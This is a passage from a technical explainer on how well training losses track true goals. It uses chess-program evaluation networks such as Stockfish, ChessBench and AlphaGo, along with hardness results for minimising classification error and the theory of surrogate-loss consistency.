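| 70% program score, 30% result | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.04 |

The blunder lowers the forecasts for all three good boards with result labels, but immediately affects only the third with temporal-difference labels. A strong program can score even the third board as good, because the mistake was White's choice of move from there.

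The weakness of temporal-difference labels is that most are the network's own guesses. A game's result affects the scores of opening boards only after passing back through many estimates, and Thrun blamed this for NeuroChess's very poor openings. The network could also get a low error without learning any chess by scoring every board 0, since each estimate would then match the next and the only errors would be at the ends of games. Thrun had to make training respond 20 times as strongly to final boards to prevent this.

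NeuroChess won 316 of 2,400 games (about 13%) against GNU-Chess, a free program that researchers often used for comparison, when both programs searched two plies ahead. That version of NeuroChess used a second network, trained on 120,000 expert games to predict how a position would develop. Without that network, NeuroChess won 239 games.

Scores from a strong program are less noisy than game results, but a network trained on them also learns that program's mistakes. Stockfish has relied on such scores since its first network in 2020. For version 14, its developers combined billions of boards scored by Leela Chess Zero with billions scored by Stockfish. For version 19, they used hundreds of billions of boards, all rescored by a strong Leela network, according to the release announcement.

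Stockfish's *Update default net to nn-b1e55edbea57.nnue* mentions repeated reports of the program misplaying endgames, possibly because its training data reflected Leela's weaknesses there. Endgame tables can correct some of the labels in such data. Xu (2023), in *Dev Builds » 20230227-2107*, describes using tables for up to seven pieces to rescore endgames in Stockfish's training data.

Stockfish's training software can also mix scores with results. It converts the program's score to an expected result between 0 and 1, then calculates

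label = λ × converted score + (1 − λ) × game result

The label depends only on the score when λ = 1 and only on the result when λ = 0. For the network in that update, Stockfish's developers began training with λ = 1.0 and lowered it to 0.7 by the end. A board with a converted score of 0.80 therefore had a label of 0.80 at the start of training. By the end, its label was 0.56 if the player lost and 0.86 if the player won.

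The right mix of game results and computer scores depends partly on what the developer wants the program to learn. In the forum discussion *Stockfish NNUE style*, Albert Silver (2020) gave the example of Mikhail Tal, a former world champion who won many games with moves that computers rate as dubious. To train a network on what worked for Tal, Silver suggested setting λ to 0, since a computer would give low scores to the moves that won those games.

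The trainer can also skip some boards whose score disagrees with the result. Sobczyk reports that this helps with some datasets but may not help with others. When Stockfish's developers increased the skipping for the same network, the network gained about 2.5 Elo points in a test of 46,528 short games. They had also changed the method for adjusting the parameters, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the skipping.

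### Choosing the finished network

Stockfish's developers still use matches to decide which trained network to keep. According to Stockfish's documentation, the project's training tools include a script that plays checkpoints against each other during a run and ranks them by the results. Sobczyk recommends comparing networks by games whenever a change to the data or the loss makes their validation losses incomparable. He also warns that a run occasionally produces a much weaker network even though its loss looks normal.

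Matches also test a network's speed, while the loss measures only the quality of its forecasts. A slow network leaves less time for search. DeepChess took four times as long as Falcon to evaluate a board, and with equal time the two programs played about equally well. When David and colleagues gave DeepChess four times as much time, it won by 63.5 to 36.5.

Stockfish's developers faced the same trade-off in August 2026 with a network that evaluated boards better but more slowly. According to Next Chess Move, it failed its first test, which used short games. With much more thinking time, it beat the existing network by 18,989 wins to 18,641 over 71,720 games, and the developers adopted it.

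## Do better board classifiers win more games?

Better board classifiers usually win more games. A large improvement in a classifier normally makes the program stronger, but a small one often doesn't, and sometimes the network with the higher error is the better player.

### A hundred classifiers in one program

*A comparison of generalization techniques on supervised chess evaluation functions* (Swart, 2021) tested the link directly with 102 small neural networks. Each network learned to predict from a single board whether the player to move would win, draw or lose. Most trained with log loss on about 430,000 human games from Lichess. Swart then used boards from 58,500 other games to measure each network's accuracy, the share of boards on which its most probable result was the real one.

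Swart then put each network into Stockfish in place of its usual evaluation function. Each resulting program played 500 games against a weakened Stockfish, and its score determined its Elo rating. In nearly all the matches, each side could search 50,000 positions, so a slow network had no disadvantage.

A correlation is 1 when two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 when they have no such relation and −1 when one falls as the other rises. Swart found these correlations with the Elo rating:

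| Measure of the network | Correlation with Elo |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on new boards, using only the win and loss probabilities | 0.74 |
| Accuracy on new boards | 0.73 |
| Accuracy on new boards, with wins, draws and losses weighted equally | 0.35 |
| Accuracy on the training boards | −0.07 |

Training accuracy was no guide to playing strength. It depends on which games a network trained on and how well it memorised them. In a preliminary experiment, networks that trained on 11,106 games between computer programs got 62.5% of their own training boards right, compared with 59.6% for the standard design. But their ratings were about 1,100, while the standard design's was about 2,000.

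The correlation of 0.73 is more impressive than it looks, because the networks' accuracies hardly differ. All but one of Swart's 102 networks scored between 58% and 61%. The result of a game between people is hard to predict from one board, and even Stockfish's own evaluation function was right on only 62.7% of the boards. Leaving out the one unusually inaccurate network and six that played with a shorter search, a straight line fitted to the individual results in the dissertation's appendix rises by about 200 Elo points for each extra percentage point of accuracy. But the networks typically lie almost 90 points above or below that line, so a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point is weak evidence of which of two networks is stronger.

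Swart trained each design three times, with different random starting parameters. According to the appendix, the most accurate of the three networks was also the strongest in 11 of 34 designs, which is about what chance would produce, so accuracy was not a reliable guide at this scale. Some of the mismatch between accuracy and strength comes from the matches, since 500 games leave an uncertainty of roughly 15 to 30 Elo points, but that is too little to explain all of it. In one design, the least accurate network had a rating of 2134, and the two more accurate ones had 2044 and 2018.

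Swart also compared two designs that differed only in the function each unit applies to its input. Both had an average accuracy of 59.51%, but their average ratings were 2140 and 2061. Swart concluded that developers can't rely on accuracy alone to improve an evaluation function. The conclusion is reasonable, but this pair is weak evidence for it. Each average comes from only three networks, and the ratings overlap, ranging from 2114 to 2177 for the first design and from 2018 to 2134 for the second. Swart did not test whether the gap was statistically significant. In a standard test on the six ratings, the probability that two equally good designs would differ by at least this much is more than 10%.

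The other comparisons in the dissertation need similar caution. Swart ran 38 tests and accepted a difference as real if its p-value was below 0.10, whereas most researchers require 0.05. At that threshold, about four tests would be expected to pass by chance even if no two designs differed.

A clearer mismatch appeared in two networks that trained on human games first and computer games afterwards. The first was less accurate, at 22.7% to 57.5%, but had the higher rating, at 1754 to 1508. Its accuracy was low because it predicted far too many draws. The program never used the draw probability directly, because it scored a board by subtracting the probability of losing from the probability of winning. On the measure that counts only wins and losses, the first network was slightly ahead, at 58.3% to 57.6%.

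### Errors that change the move

A chess program uses its forecasts to compare boards, so an error matters only if it changes the result of a comparison. Suppose a program has two moves to choose from:

| | Move A | Move B | Average error | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of winning | 0.60 | 0.55 | | |
| Forecast of network X | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.15 | A |
| Forecast of network Y | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.03 | B |

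Network X has five times the error of network Y but picks the better move, because it overrates both boards by the same amount. Network Y's errors are small, but it overrates the worse board and underrates the better one, so it picks the worse move and lowers the program's chance of winning by five percentage points. If the two moves had been equally good, neither network's errors would have affected the program's chance of winning.

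Gomboc, Buro and Marsland, in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance*, argue from this that developers should judge an evaluation function by how well it ranks boards. An ordinary chess search only ever asks whether one board is better than another. They measured the ranking with Kendall's tau, which compares two orderings of the same items, here the program's and an expert's:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

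Four boards make six pairs. If the program orders one pair wrongly, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau depends only on the order of the boards, so adding 0.1 to every score doesn't change it.

In practice, the sizes of the scores have some effect, not only their order. Many programs save time by skipping lines of play whose scores are too far behind, as Gomboc and colleagues acknowledge. AlphaGo's search also averages the scores of many boards, and the size of each score affects the average.

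To check that tau reflects playing strength, the researchers used 649,698 positions from published games, each graded by an expert on a seven-point scale from "Black has a decisive advantage" to "White has a decisive advantage". They compared these grades with the scores of Crafty, a strong open-source program. Tau was 0.21 when Crafty searched one ply ahead and rose with every extra ply, to 0.64 at ten. Programs play better when they search deeper, so tau rose with playing strength.

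They then set 11 of Crafty's evaluation settings to poor values and let a computer adjust them to raise tau. At intervals, the adjusted version played matches against the normal version, whose settings Crafty's author had refined by hand over years.

| Rounds of tuning | Score over 60 games | Score over 400 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| 200 | 40.8% | 35.0% |
| 300 | 56.7% | 51.0% |
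| 400 | 55.0% | 50.1% |
| 500 | 51.7% | 44.6% |
| 600 | 49.2% | 49.5% |

For the first 300 rounds, raising tau made the program much stronger, until it played as well as the original. After that, the match scores stopped improving even though tau kept rising slowly. The scores may even have fallen slightly, but the evidence is weak because the last score is close to the best one, and a score over 400 games has a standard error of about two percentage points.

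A second run, which started from Crafty's normal settings, shows that tau also depends on which boards are used to compute it. The tuning raised the weight on king safety to almost four times its usual value, and after 125 rounds the program scored only 34% over 60 games. Gomboc and colleagues traced the problem to their sample. Some grades were much more common than others, so the tuning gave up accuracy on the rare grades to gain it on the common ones. The problem disappeared when they used equal numbers of each grade.

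Counting how often a program finds the best move has a similar weakness to scoring its forecasts, although it seems closer to the goal of winning games. The developers of Deep Thought, the forerunner of IBM's Deep Blue, tuned their program to agree with grandmasters' moves. Gomboc and colleagues quote the developers' conclusion that this was "not really the same thing" as playing more strongly.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) provides a more recent comparison. It introduces ChessBench, a dataset of 10 million human games in which Stockfish scored every board and every legal move. The paper's networks choose moves without search, so their strength depends almost entirely on the quality of their predictions. The researchers trained three networks, each with 9 million parameters, on boards from the same million games. One predicted the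 value of each move, another predicted the value of a board, and the third predicted Stockfish's best move.

| Training target | Best move found | Puzzles solved | Kendall's tau | Elo above the copying network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 63.0% | 83.3% | 0.259 | 492 |
| Value of a board | 58.5% | 77.5% | 0.215 | 257 |
| Stockfish's best move | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0.116 | 0 |

The network in the top row, which valued moves, had an unfair advantage. It had about 30 times as many training examples as the others, because a board has about 30 legal moves. When Ruoss and colleagues trained all three networks on 40 million examples each, the two value networks were equally strong.

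The networks in the other two rows can be compared fairly because they had almost the same amount of data. They differ by only 1.8 percentage points in how often they find the best move, but by 11.8 points on puzzles and 257 in Elo. The likely reason is that move accuracy treats all wrong moves alike. A network that plays the second-best move and one that gives away its queen both score zero for that board. The copying network's labels also identify only the best move, not how bad the others are. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that this missing information explains most of the difference in strength.

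Puzzle accuracy is also an imperfect guide to playing strength. A network solves a chess puzzle only if it plays a particular sequence of moves in full. A 9-million-parameter network that predicted move values and trained on all 10 million games solved 88.9% of 10,000 puzzles. Leela Chess Zero's policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, solved 88.6%. But in a tournament without search, Leela's network had a rating of 2292 and the other 2025. Puzzles mostly test sharp tactics, while much of a normal game consists of quieter decisions. Leela's network also receives the earlier moves of the game, which helps it avoid draws by repetition, so part of the 267-point gap may not come from judging boards better.

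Among networks of one type, the measures agreed much more closely. As Ruoss and colleagues enlarged their own network from 9 million to 270 million parameters, its loss on new boards fell, its puzzle score rose from 88.9% to 95.4%, and its rating rose from 2025 to 2299.

### Scores that stop at 100%

The ChessBench networks sometimes failed to win games they had almost won. The proxy itself caused this, and a more accurate network would have had the same problem.

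The networks predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. To turn this into a classification task, Ruoss and colleagues divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins. The top bin starts at 99.2%, which corresponds to an advantage of about 13 pawns under their formula for converting Stockfish's scores to percentages. That is a little more than a queen and a knight. Every larger advantage goes into the same bin, as does every position in which Stockfish has found a forced checkmate, regardless of how many moves it takes.

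When several moves all belong in the top bin, the network has no basis for choosing among them. In one game, the program could force checkmate in three moves but played a move that led to checkmate in five. That would have been harmless if it had continued with the same plan, but it evaluates each board separately, so it could switch plans every turn. Each extra move also risks throwing away the win. If that risk were 1% per move, a program that spent 50 moves switching plans would throw away the win about 40% of the time.

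A network can have the lowest possible loss on all these boards and still play this way. The labels are accurate for Stockfish, which would win from these boards, but too high for a program that can't finish a won game. Ruoss and colleagues fixed the problem outside the network. If the top five moves all have predicted values above 99%, their program checks them with Stockfish and plays the one Stockfish rates highest.

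### A stronger network with a higher loss

Stockfish's developers ran into the mismatch soon after they began using neural networks. In November 2020, Linscott's *Pytorch NNUE training* described new training software whose networks were still about 80 Elo points weaker than Stockfish's best one. When the developers tested the best network with the new software's loss function, it had a higher loss than the weaker networks. Linscott concluded that the loss was correlated with Elo but did not represent it well.

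Part of the explanation may be a difference in scale. The loss function converted a network's score to a chance of winning by dividing it by 600 and then applying the standard formula for board classifiers. The older software, which the new software was meant to match, divided by about 361. A score of 400 means a 75% chance of winning on the old scale and 66% on the new one. A network that fits one scale will have a higher loss on the other, even though it ranks the boards identically. But scale can't fully explain why the new networks were weaker, because Linscott reported that training with the old value didn't help much. The team had also just found errors in the game results in their data, which made some of their experiments suspect.

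More accurate labels did not guarantee a stronger network either. The team had been training on scores from five-ply searches. When they trained a network from scratch on a billion examples scored by 20-ply searches, it was far weaker. Linscott said the network could not learn from scores that deep. A 20-ply score can depend on a long tactical sequence that a small, fast network is unlikely to recognise from the position being scored.

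The loss and the rating can move in opposite directions during a single run. *Searching by learning* (Wang, 2021) studied programs that learn by playing themselves, as AlphaZero does, on small boards for Othello, Connect Four and Gobang (a game of getting stones in a row). The network in such a program outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. Each output has its own loss, and AlphaZero minimises the sum of the two losses. The study compared minimising the move loss alone, the result loss alone, their sum and their product, with eight runs for each.

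In Connect Four on a five-by-five board, the programs' Elo ratings fell during training even though their losses also fell. On a six-by-six board, minimising the result loss clearly improved play, while minimising the move loss alone soon stopped helping. In five-by-five Othello, ratings rose with all four choices of loss, and fastest with the move loss. The best loss to minimise depended on the game, and was usually not the sum of the move and result losses.

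Wang points out that these ratings can't show which of two runs produced the stronger player, because they come from matches between versions of a program within the same run. Self-play also changes the test as training goes on. If a program's games become more alike, their results become easier to predict, and the loss can fall without any improvement in play. This may have happened in five-by-five Connect Four, where the result loss dropped to about zero when the program minimised the sum or the product.

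### What search does to a network's errors

AlphaGo provides some of the best evidence that accuracy helps inside a program that searches. Silver and colleagues trained policy networks of four sizes to predict the moves of expert Go players. At various points in training, they put each network into AlphaGo and played matches against the version used for official games. In their plot, which covers accuracies of about 50% to 59% and win rates from 0% to 70%, small gains in accuracy went with large gains in win rate. This agrees with Swart's results in chess, which also compared networks of the same type doing the same job in the same program.

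This relationship did not hold when the networks were trained in different ways. Silver and colleagues took the network that best imitated human players and trained it further to win games. The new network beat the original more than 80% of the time when neither used search, but the original worked better inside AlphaGo's search. The developers attribute this to people choosing from a variety of promising moves, while the new network concentrates on a single best one. A search needs several good candidates to explore because it can determine which is best.

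AlphaGo's value network was consistently more accurate at predicting who would win than quickly playing out the rest of the game with a simple policy. But a version of AlphaGo that weighted both estimates equally won at least 95% of its games against versions that used other mixtures, including the value network alone. The two methods made different mistakes, so the less accurate one could still correct the other.

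Search can also make errors worse, because it looks for the highest score. Suppose a program has 30 moves that all give it a 50% chance of winning, and the network's forecasts are typically off by five percentage points in a random direction. The highest of the 30 forecasts will be about 60% on average, so the program will probably pick a move that the network overrates. This is harmless when all the moves are equally good, but if some are blunders, the program will tend to pick the blunders that the network overrates.

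A network's average error on ordinary games may not reveal that it badly overrates a rare type of board. A type that appears once in 10,000 positions hardly affects the average. But a search through 50,000 positions can easily come across such a board, and the program will play towards it unless the search finds a reply that prevents it. NeuroChess's tendency to move its queen to the centre was an error of this kind.

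Ruoss and colleagues measured how much worse a network can play on unfamiliar boards. Their 9-million-parameter network was rated 2054 on Lichess in normal chess. Its rating was 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game. The pieces move by the same rules, but the boards look different from those in training.

The mix of training boards also had a large effect. The researchers normally removed duplicates, so the network saw each board equally often. When they showed it boards as often as they occur in real games, common opening positions took up more of the training, and the network solved 49.9% of the puzzles rather than 83.3%. A developer who wanted the lowest average error on real games might well choose the second mix, since it matches how often each board occurs.

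Developers can also use what they know about the search to choose training boards. Stockfish normally plays out captures before it evaluates a board, so its network rarely evaluates a position in the middle of an exchange. Linscott's team tried leaving out boards where the best move was a capture, and reported that this worked quite well. A network trained this way might do worse on a test with every kind of board, but the program would seldom use it on the kinds left out of training.

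A program can play well despite some errors, but one error at the wrong moment can decide a game. Chess masters who reviewed games by the 270-million-parameter network found that most of its losses to other programs came from a single tactical blunder. Its average error over the rest of the game had little effect on those results.

### The cost of a slower network

As DeepChess's matches showed, a more accurate network can lose its advantage by slowing the program down. AlphaGo's larger policy networks predicted moves better but took longer to run during search (Silver et al.). To play out games quickly, AlphaGo used a much simpler policy that predicted only 24.2% of expert moves, compared with 57.0% for the main network. The simpler policy chose a move in 2 microseconds instead of 3 milliseconds, which made it 1,500 times as fast.

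Swart set an equal limit on positions, so the ratings show how well the networks would play if their forecasts took no extra time. On one processor core, Stockfish's usual evaluation function could score about 1.5 million boards a second, and Swart estimated that a neural network would be at least 100 times slower. Because of this difference in speed, Swart concluded that large networks were almost certainly not worth using with Stockfish's kind of search. Stockfish has succeeded with neural networks, but they use a specialised design that can evaluate boards very quickly.

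Extra time can improve play more when used for search than for a larger network. On the same type of chip, Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter network averaged 57 milliseconds per move and had a tournament rating of 2299. Leela Chess Zero, with a short search, averaged 116 milliseconds and had a rating of 2858. The two also differ in training and inputs, so search doesn't account for the whole gap. But Leela's value network had a rating of 2418 without search, so adding search raised the rating by 440 points without changing the network's error on individual boards.

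## Is the true error hard to minimise outside chess?

In general, a computer has no efficient way to find the classifier that makes the fewest errors on a fixed set of labelled examples, even if the classifier is only a straight line. This is hard even though the computer can quickly calculate the error rate of any given classifier, which doesn't depend on opponents' replies or dozens of moves as a chess program's win rate does.

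### A threshold that gets stuck

Suppose a classifier predicts a win for White if White's lead in pawns is above a threshold t. Its training set has six boards. White lost from leads of −5, −1 and 1, and won from leads of −3, 2 and 4.

| Threshold t | Errors |
|---|---|
| below −5 | 3 |
| −5 to −3 | 2 |
| −3 to −1 | 3 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 |
| above 4 | 3 |

If t starts at −4, the classifier makes two errors. Moving t to −3.9 changes none of its predictions, so the gradient is zero. Larger steps don't help much either, because the classifier makes three errors in the ranges on both sides. The best thresholds lie between 1 and 2, but the error near −4 doesn't indicate which way to move t.

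A computer can still solve this problem easily by trying one threshold from each of the seven ranges. A million boards would give about a million ranges, which is very little work for a computer. Gradient descent fails on the flat steps, but they don't make the problem hard when there is only a single feature (one number describing each example).

### The cost of trying every line

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The boundary between its two answers is a straight line with two features, a plane with three, and the higher-dimensional equivalent with more. Below, "line" means any of these.

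A line can take infinitely many positions, but it can split a finite set of examples in only a limited number of ways, at most 9,902 for 100 points on a flat chart. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (He and Little, 2023) proves that a computer can find the best split by checking only the lines that pass through D of the examples, where D is the number of features.

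With two features, a computer can find a line with the fewest possible errors by drawing a line through every pair of examples and counting the errors among the rest. This works because you can slide any such line until it touches one example, then pivot it around that example until it touches another, without any example crossing it. A tiny nudge can then put each of those two examples on the correct side. The same count also gives the errors of the reversed classifier. If a line through 2 of 100 examples gets 70 of the others wrong, swapping its two answers leaves 28 errors.

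For N examples, the number of steps is on the order of N^(D+1).

| Examples | Features | Order of steps | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10^6 | a thousandth of a second |
| 100 | 5 | 10^12 | 17 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10^33 | 3 × 10^16 years |

The formula leaves out constant factors, which matter here. The order in which the computer picks the ten examples makes no difference, so the last figure falls to about 3 × 10^26 steps, which would still take more than 8 billion years. For DeepChess's 3.9 million boards, each described by 773 numbers, the number of steps would have thousands of digits.

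On small datasets, we can use exact search to measure how much accuracy the usual methods lose. He and Little tested six datasets, with 72 to 975 examples and two to six features. Logistic regression, which minimises log loss, was 0.4 to 7 percentage points less accurate on the training data than the best linear classifier. On a dataset of 704 examples, it made 24 errors, while the best linear classifier made 19.

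The advantage on new examples is less clear. *Deep-ICE* (He, Miao and Little, 2025) compared exact lines with lines that gradient descent found using log loss. The exact lines were more accurate on held-out data in all five datasets where the researchers ran the full search. The gain was 20 percentage points in the smallest dataset, which has 72 examples. In the other four it was 0.4 to 2.8 points, roughly equal to or smaller than the variation in accuracy between held-out portions.

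Some methods target the 0-1 loss without searching for the overall best line. *Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines* (2026) reports that in experiments, at some settings, a solution that beats only its neighbours on 0-1 loss can classify better than the overall best solution for the hinge loss, another common surrogate.

### Why a shortcut is unlikely

If some line classifies every example correctly, a computer can find one efficiently. Each example places a condition on the weights, since the weighted total must be above the threshold for one class and below it for the other. Linear programming, a standard method for problems of this form, finds weights that meet all the conditions.

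If no line meets all the conditions, the computer has to choose which examples to get wrong. With 100 examples and 10 unavoidable errors, there are 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose the ten. When the number of features can grow, finding the line with the fewest errors is NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would also give an efficient algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as large sudoku puzzles. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists for NP-hard problems, but the question, known as P versus NP, was still open in late November 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026).

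An approximate answer might be good enough in practice, so researchers also studied how close an efficient algorithm can get. An early proof showed only that no efficient algorithm can guarantee coming within about 0.4% of the largest possible number of correct answers. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2009) proved a much stronger limit in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*.

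Each example consists of yes-or-no features, and the underlying rule is a list of conditions that must all hold. A spam rule might be "contains 'prize', contains 'urgent', and comes from an unknown sender". Even if some such rule is right on 99% of the examples, it is NP-hard to find a line that is right on 51%. The same is true of 99.9% and 50.1%, and of any other fixed margin. Getting half right takes no learning, because either "always spam" or "never spam" does at least that well.

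A good line exists in these cases, and the only difficulty is finding it. For the spam rule, the classifier can count how many of the three conditions hold and output "spam" if the count is above 2.5.

### Learners that can output any classifier

The theorem of Feldman and colleagues applies to algorithms that must output a line. A learner might do better with a neural network or another classifier, even when a line would fit the data well. Nobody has shown that the problem is NP-hard when the learner can output any classifier, so the evidence against an efficient solution depends on other assumptions.

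In *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, Daniely (2016) proved that if a certain problem about equations is as hard as it seems, no efficient learner can reliably do noticeably better than guessing, even when some line separates the two classes with an error rate as low as 1% or 0.1%. Earlier results for unrestricted learners had ruled out only matching the best line exactly. In the equation problem, each equation states whether an odd or an even number of certain variables are true. If one setting of the variables satisfies every equation, school algebra can find it. But if a small share of the equations are wrong, it seems very hard even to tell the list from a random one, in which no setting satisfies much more than half of the equations.

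In *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, Tiegel (2023) reached a similar conclusion by assuming that it is hard to find short steps between the points of a high-dimensional grid. Cryptographers rely on the same assumption. Some of the US encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers use related grid problems, and the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 do not affect those standards.

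Tiegel's hard dataset consists of thin, evenly spaced layers of points, with labels that alternate from one layer to the next. The layers are stacked along a hidden direction, and the data looks like a shapeless cloud to anyone who doesn't know it. Anyone who did could classify nearly every point. The boundary between the labels is a complicated curve in the original features, but it becomes a line when products of those features are added as features. Finding the direction is at least as hard as the grid problem.

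Learning is easier when the errors are few or random. Efficient methods can cope when even the best line has a small error rate, up to roughly ln(n)/n for n features, or 0.7% for 1,000 features. They can also cope with labels that are wrong at random, as Feldman and colleagues point out, so the hard cases require errors in the places that most disrupt learning.

Knowing how the examples are distributed also helps. If the features follow a bell curve, a known algorithm gets within ε of the best line's error rate. Its running time is the number of features raised to a power proportional to 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples the power. Tiegel proved that no algorithm can do much better under the same assumption.

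### From one line to a network

In a small neural network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit divides the examples with its own line, and the network combines these lines. He and colleagues extended the exact search to such networks by trying every combination of lines. With N examples, D features and K hidden units, this takes on the order of N^(DK+1) steps. For 1,000 examples, 10 features and 10 hidden units, that is 10^303 steps, and adding layers increases the number further.

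The researchers could search one tiny network completely. With two lines and 704 examples of two features each, there were about 122 billion combinations, which a graphics processor checked within minutes. The best network made 16 errors, compared with 19 for the best single line. When the same network was trained by gradient descent on log loss, it made 25 errors. One of its two lines had ended up outside the data, so it had no effect. Some of the nine extra errors may therefore come from gradient descent getting stuck rather than from log loss being the wrong thing to minimise.

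For a single line, log loss has no local minima above its lowest value, so gradient descent can get as close to that value as anyone likes. Neural networks lack this advantage. He and colleagues cite a proof that minimising squared error is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) shows that limiting the number of features, which makes the search for a single line manageable, does not make network training manageable in general. A network's developer therefore has no guarantee of reaching the minimum of even a surrogate loss.

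*The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier, 2021) proved that brute-force training of small networks is close to the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve a certain logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes a computer-checked disproof that OpenAI published in October 2026. Anthropic published a separate disproof hours later, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). Much faster exact training may therefore be possible in principle, though neither disproof provides faster software. The NP-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis.

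### Large networks that make no training errors

Large networks often reach an error rate of zero on their training data. This is consistent with the hardness theorems, which rule out only an efficient method that works on every dataset. Real datasets may be much easier than the ones in the proofs.

The problem also becomes easier when a network is large enough to fit every label, because a perfect solution then exists. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) proves that, with enough extra units in the first hidden layer, an efficient algorithm can make a network match all its training data.

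With a single feature, we can sort the examples from left to right and give the network one hidden unit for each gap between neighbours. Each unit lets the network's output change slope at one point. Starting at the first example, we choose each slope in turn so that the output hits the next label. The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of examples, and the method works for any labels, even random ones.

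Zero training error is only weak evidence that a classifier will have a low error rate on new examples. If 7 in 10 boards of a certain kind come from won games, no classifier that sees only the board can have a true error rate below 30% on them. One that makes no errors on such boards in training has memorised the results. Daniely's and Tiegel's theorems are about error on new examples and hold for any type of classifier the learning algorithm outputs, so they cover large networks too. On Tiegel's cloud of points, a network could fit every training label and still do no better than guessing on new points.

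These theorems imply that any efficient training method must fail on some of the hard datasets, whatever loss it uses, including log loss. They help explain why nobody has a fast, general method for minimising the error rate, but they don't explain why training on log loss works so well on photographs, speech or chess boards. That success must depend on regularities in real data that the proofs leave out.

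### Other obstacles for other metrics

Error rate is at least a simple average over the examples. The F-measure, a common score for finding rare items, is not. If 1% of messages are spam, a filter that never flags anything is 99% accurate but useless, and the F-measure gives it a score of 0. The formula is

F = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

How much one more false alarm lowers F depends on all the other predictions. F falls from 0.67 to 0.50 if there were one hit and one miss, but only from 0.947 to 0.942 if there were 90 hits and 10 misses. This is awkward for training on small batches, because the average of the batch scores is not the score for the whole set. Suppose one batch has one hit and no mistakes, so F is 1, and another has one hit and eight false alarms, so F is 0.2. The average is 0.6, but F for the two batches together is 0.33.

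Exhaustive search tries every possible split. As He and Little proved, this finds the best line for any measure of success that a computer can calculate for each split. The F-measure has no separate loss for each example, but that is mainly an obstacle to gradient descent.

A common type of translation score counts how many short runs of words in the model's output also appear in a person's translation. Like a chess program's win rate, this score changes in jumps as the model's parameters change. Averaging the score over every possible output, weighted by its probability, would remove the jumps. But with a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 3 × 10^89 possible outputs of 20 words, so computing the average is as impractical as summing over all chess games. The score is also only a proxy for readers' opinions, since a good translation may share few phrases with the one it is compared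 against.

The true error can be hard to minimise because some outcomes take years to observe. If a hospital wants a system that recommends treatments to maximise the number of patients alive after five years, testing each change to the system would take five years. Old records help only partly, because they show what happened under the treatment a patient received, not what would have happened under another. A company that wants to keep its customers for years has the same difficulty.

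The last obstacle is that the information doesn't exist yet, so neither a faster computer nor a proof that P equals NP would remove it. Developers have to train on something they can observe sooner, such as whether a tumour shrinks or whether a customer returns within a week. The proxy then replaces the label as well as the loss. Even a system that predicted tumour shrinkage perfectly could recommend the wrong drug, if that drug shrinks tumours without helping patients live longer.

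## When does lowering a surrogate loss guarantee a lower true error?

If a surrogate loss is of the right kind and the model can represent any function, the error rate must approach its minimum as the loss approaches its minimum. Before the loss reaches its minimum, however, the error rate can rise while the loss falls. For example, Model B had a lower log loss than Model A but made more errors.

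### Subtracting the unavoidable error

When a classifier picks the wrong class, it has given the right one a probability of at most 0.5, so its log loss on that case is at least 0.69. The error rate therefore can't exceed the average log loss divided by 0.69.

This guarantee is weak when outcomes are uncertain. On boards that players win 70% of the time, a network that correctly forecasts a 0.7 chance of winning has an average log loss of 0.61. That loss guarantees only that the network's error rate is at most 88%, but its actual error rate is 30%, which is the lowest possible on these boards.

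Theorists therefore work with excess error, the gap between a model's expected error and the lowest expected error any model could achieve. The expected error is the average over all possible cases, weighted by how likely they are, not only those in the training data. In the example, the excess log loss and the excess error rate are both zero. A surrogate loss is consistent if driving its excess to zero also drives the target's excess to zero, whatever the data.

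### The bound for one board

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, showed how to use the excess surrogate loss to bound the excess error rate. They first considered a single input, such as one board, and then averaged over inputs.

If players win from a certain board 70% of the time, a classifier that predicts "won" is wrong 30% of the time, and one that predicts "lost" is wrong 70% of the time. The worse prediction has an excess error of 0.4, the difference between the two error rates. In general, if the chance of winning is q, the excess error of the worse prediction is t = |2q − 1|.

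To pick "lost", a network has to forecast 0.5 or less. Its average log loss on this board is then at least 0.69, whereas the best forecast, 0.7, has an average of 0.61. A wrong pick therefore adds at least 0.08 to the log loss. The same subtraction works for any loss and any q:

ψ(t) = lowest average loss with the wrong pick − lowest average loss with either pick

For log loss, ψ(t) is about t²/2, which gives 0.08 when t is 0.4.

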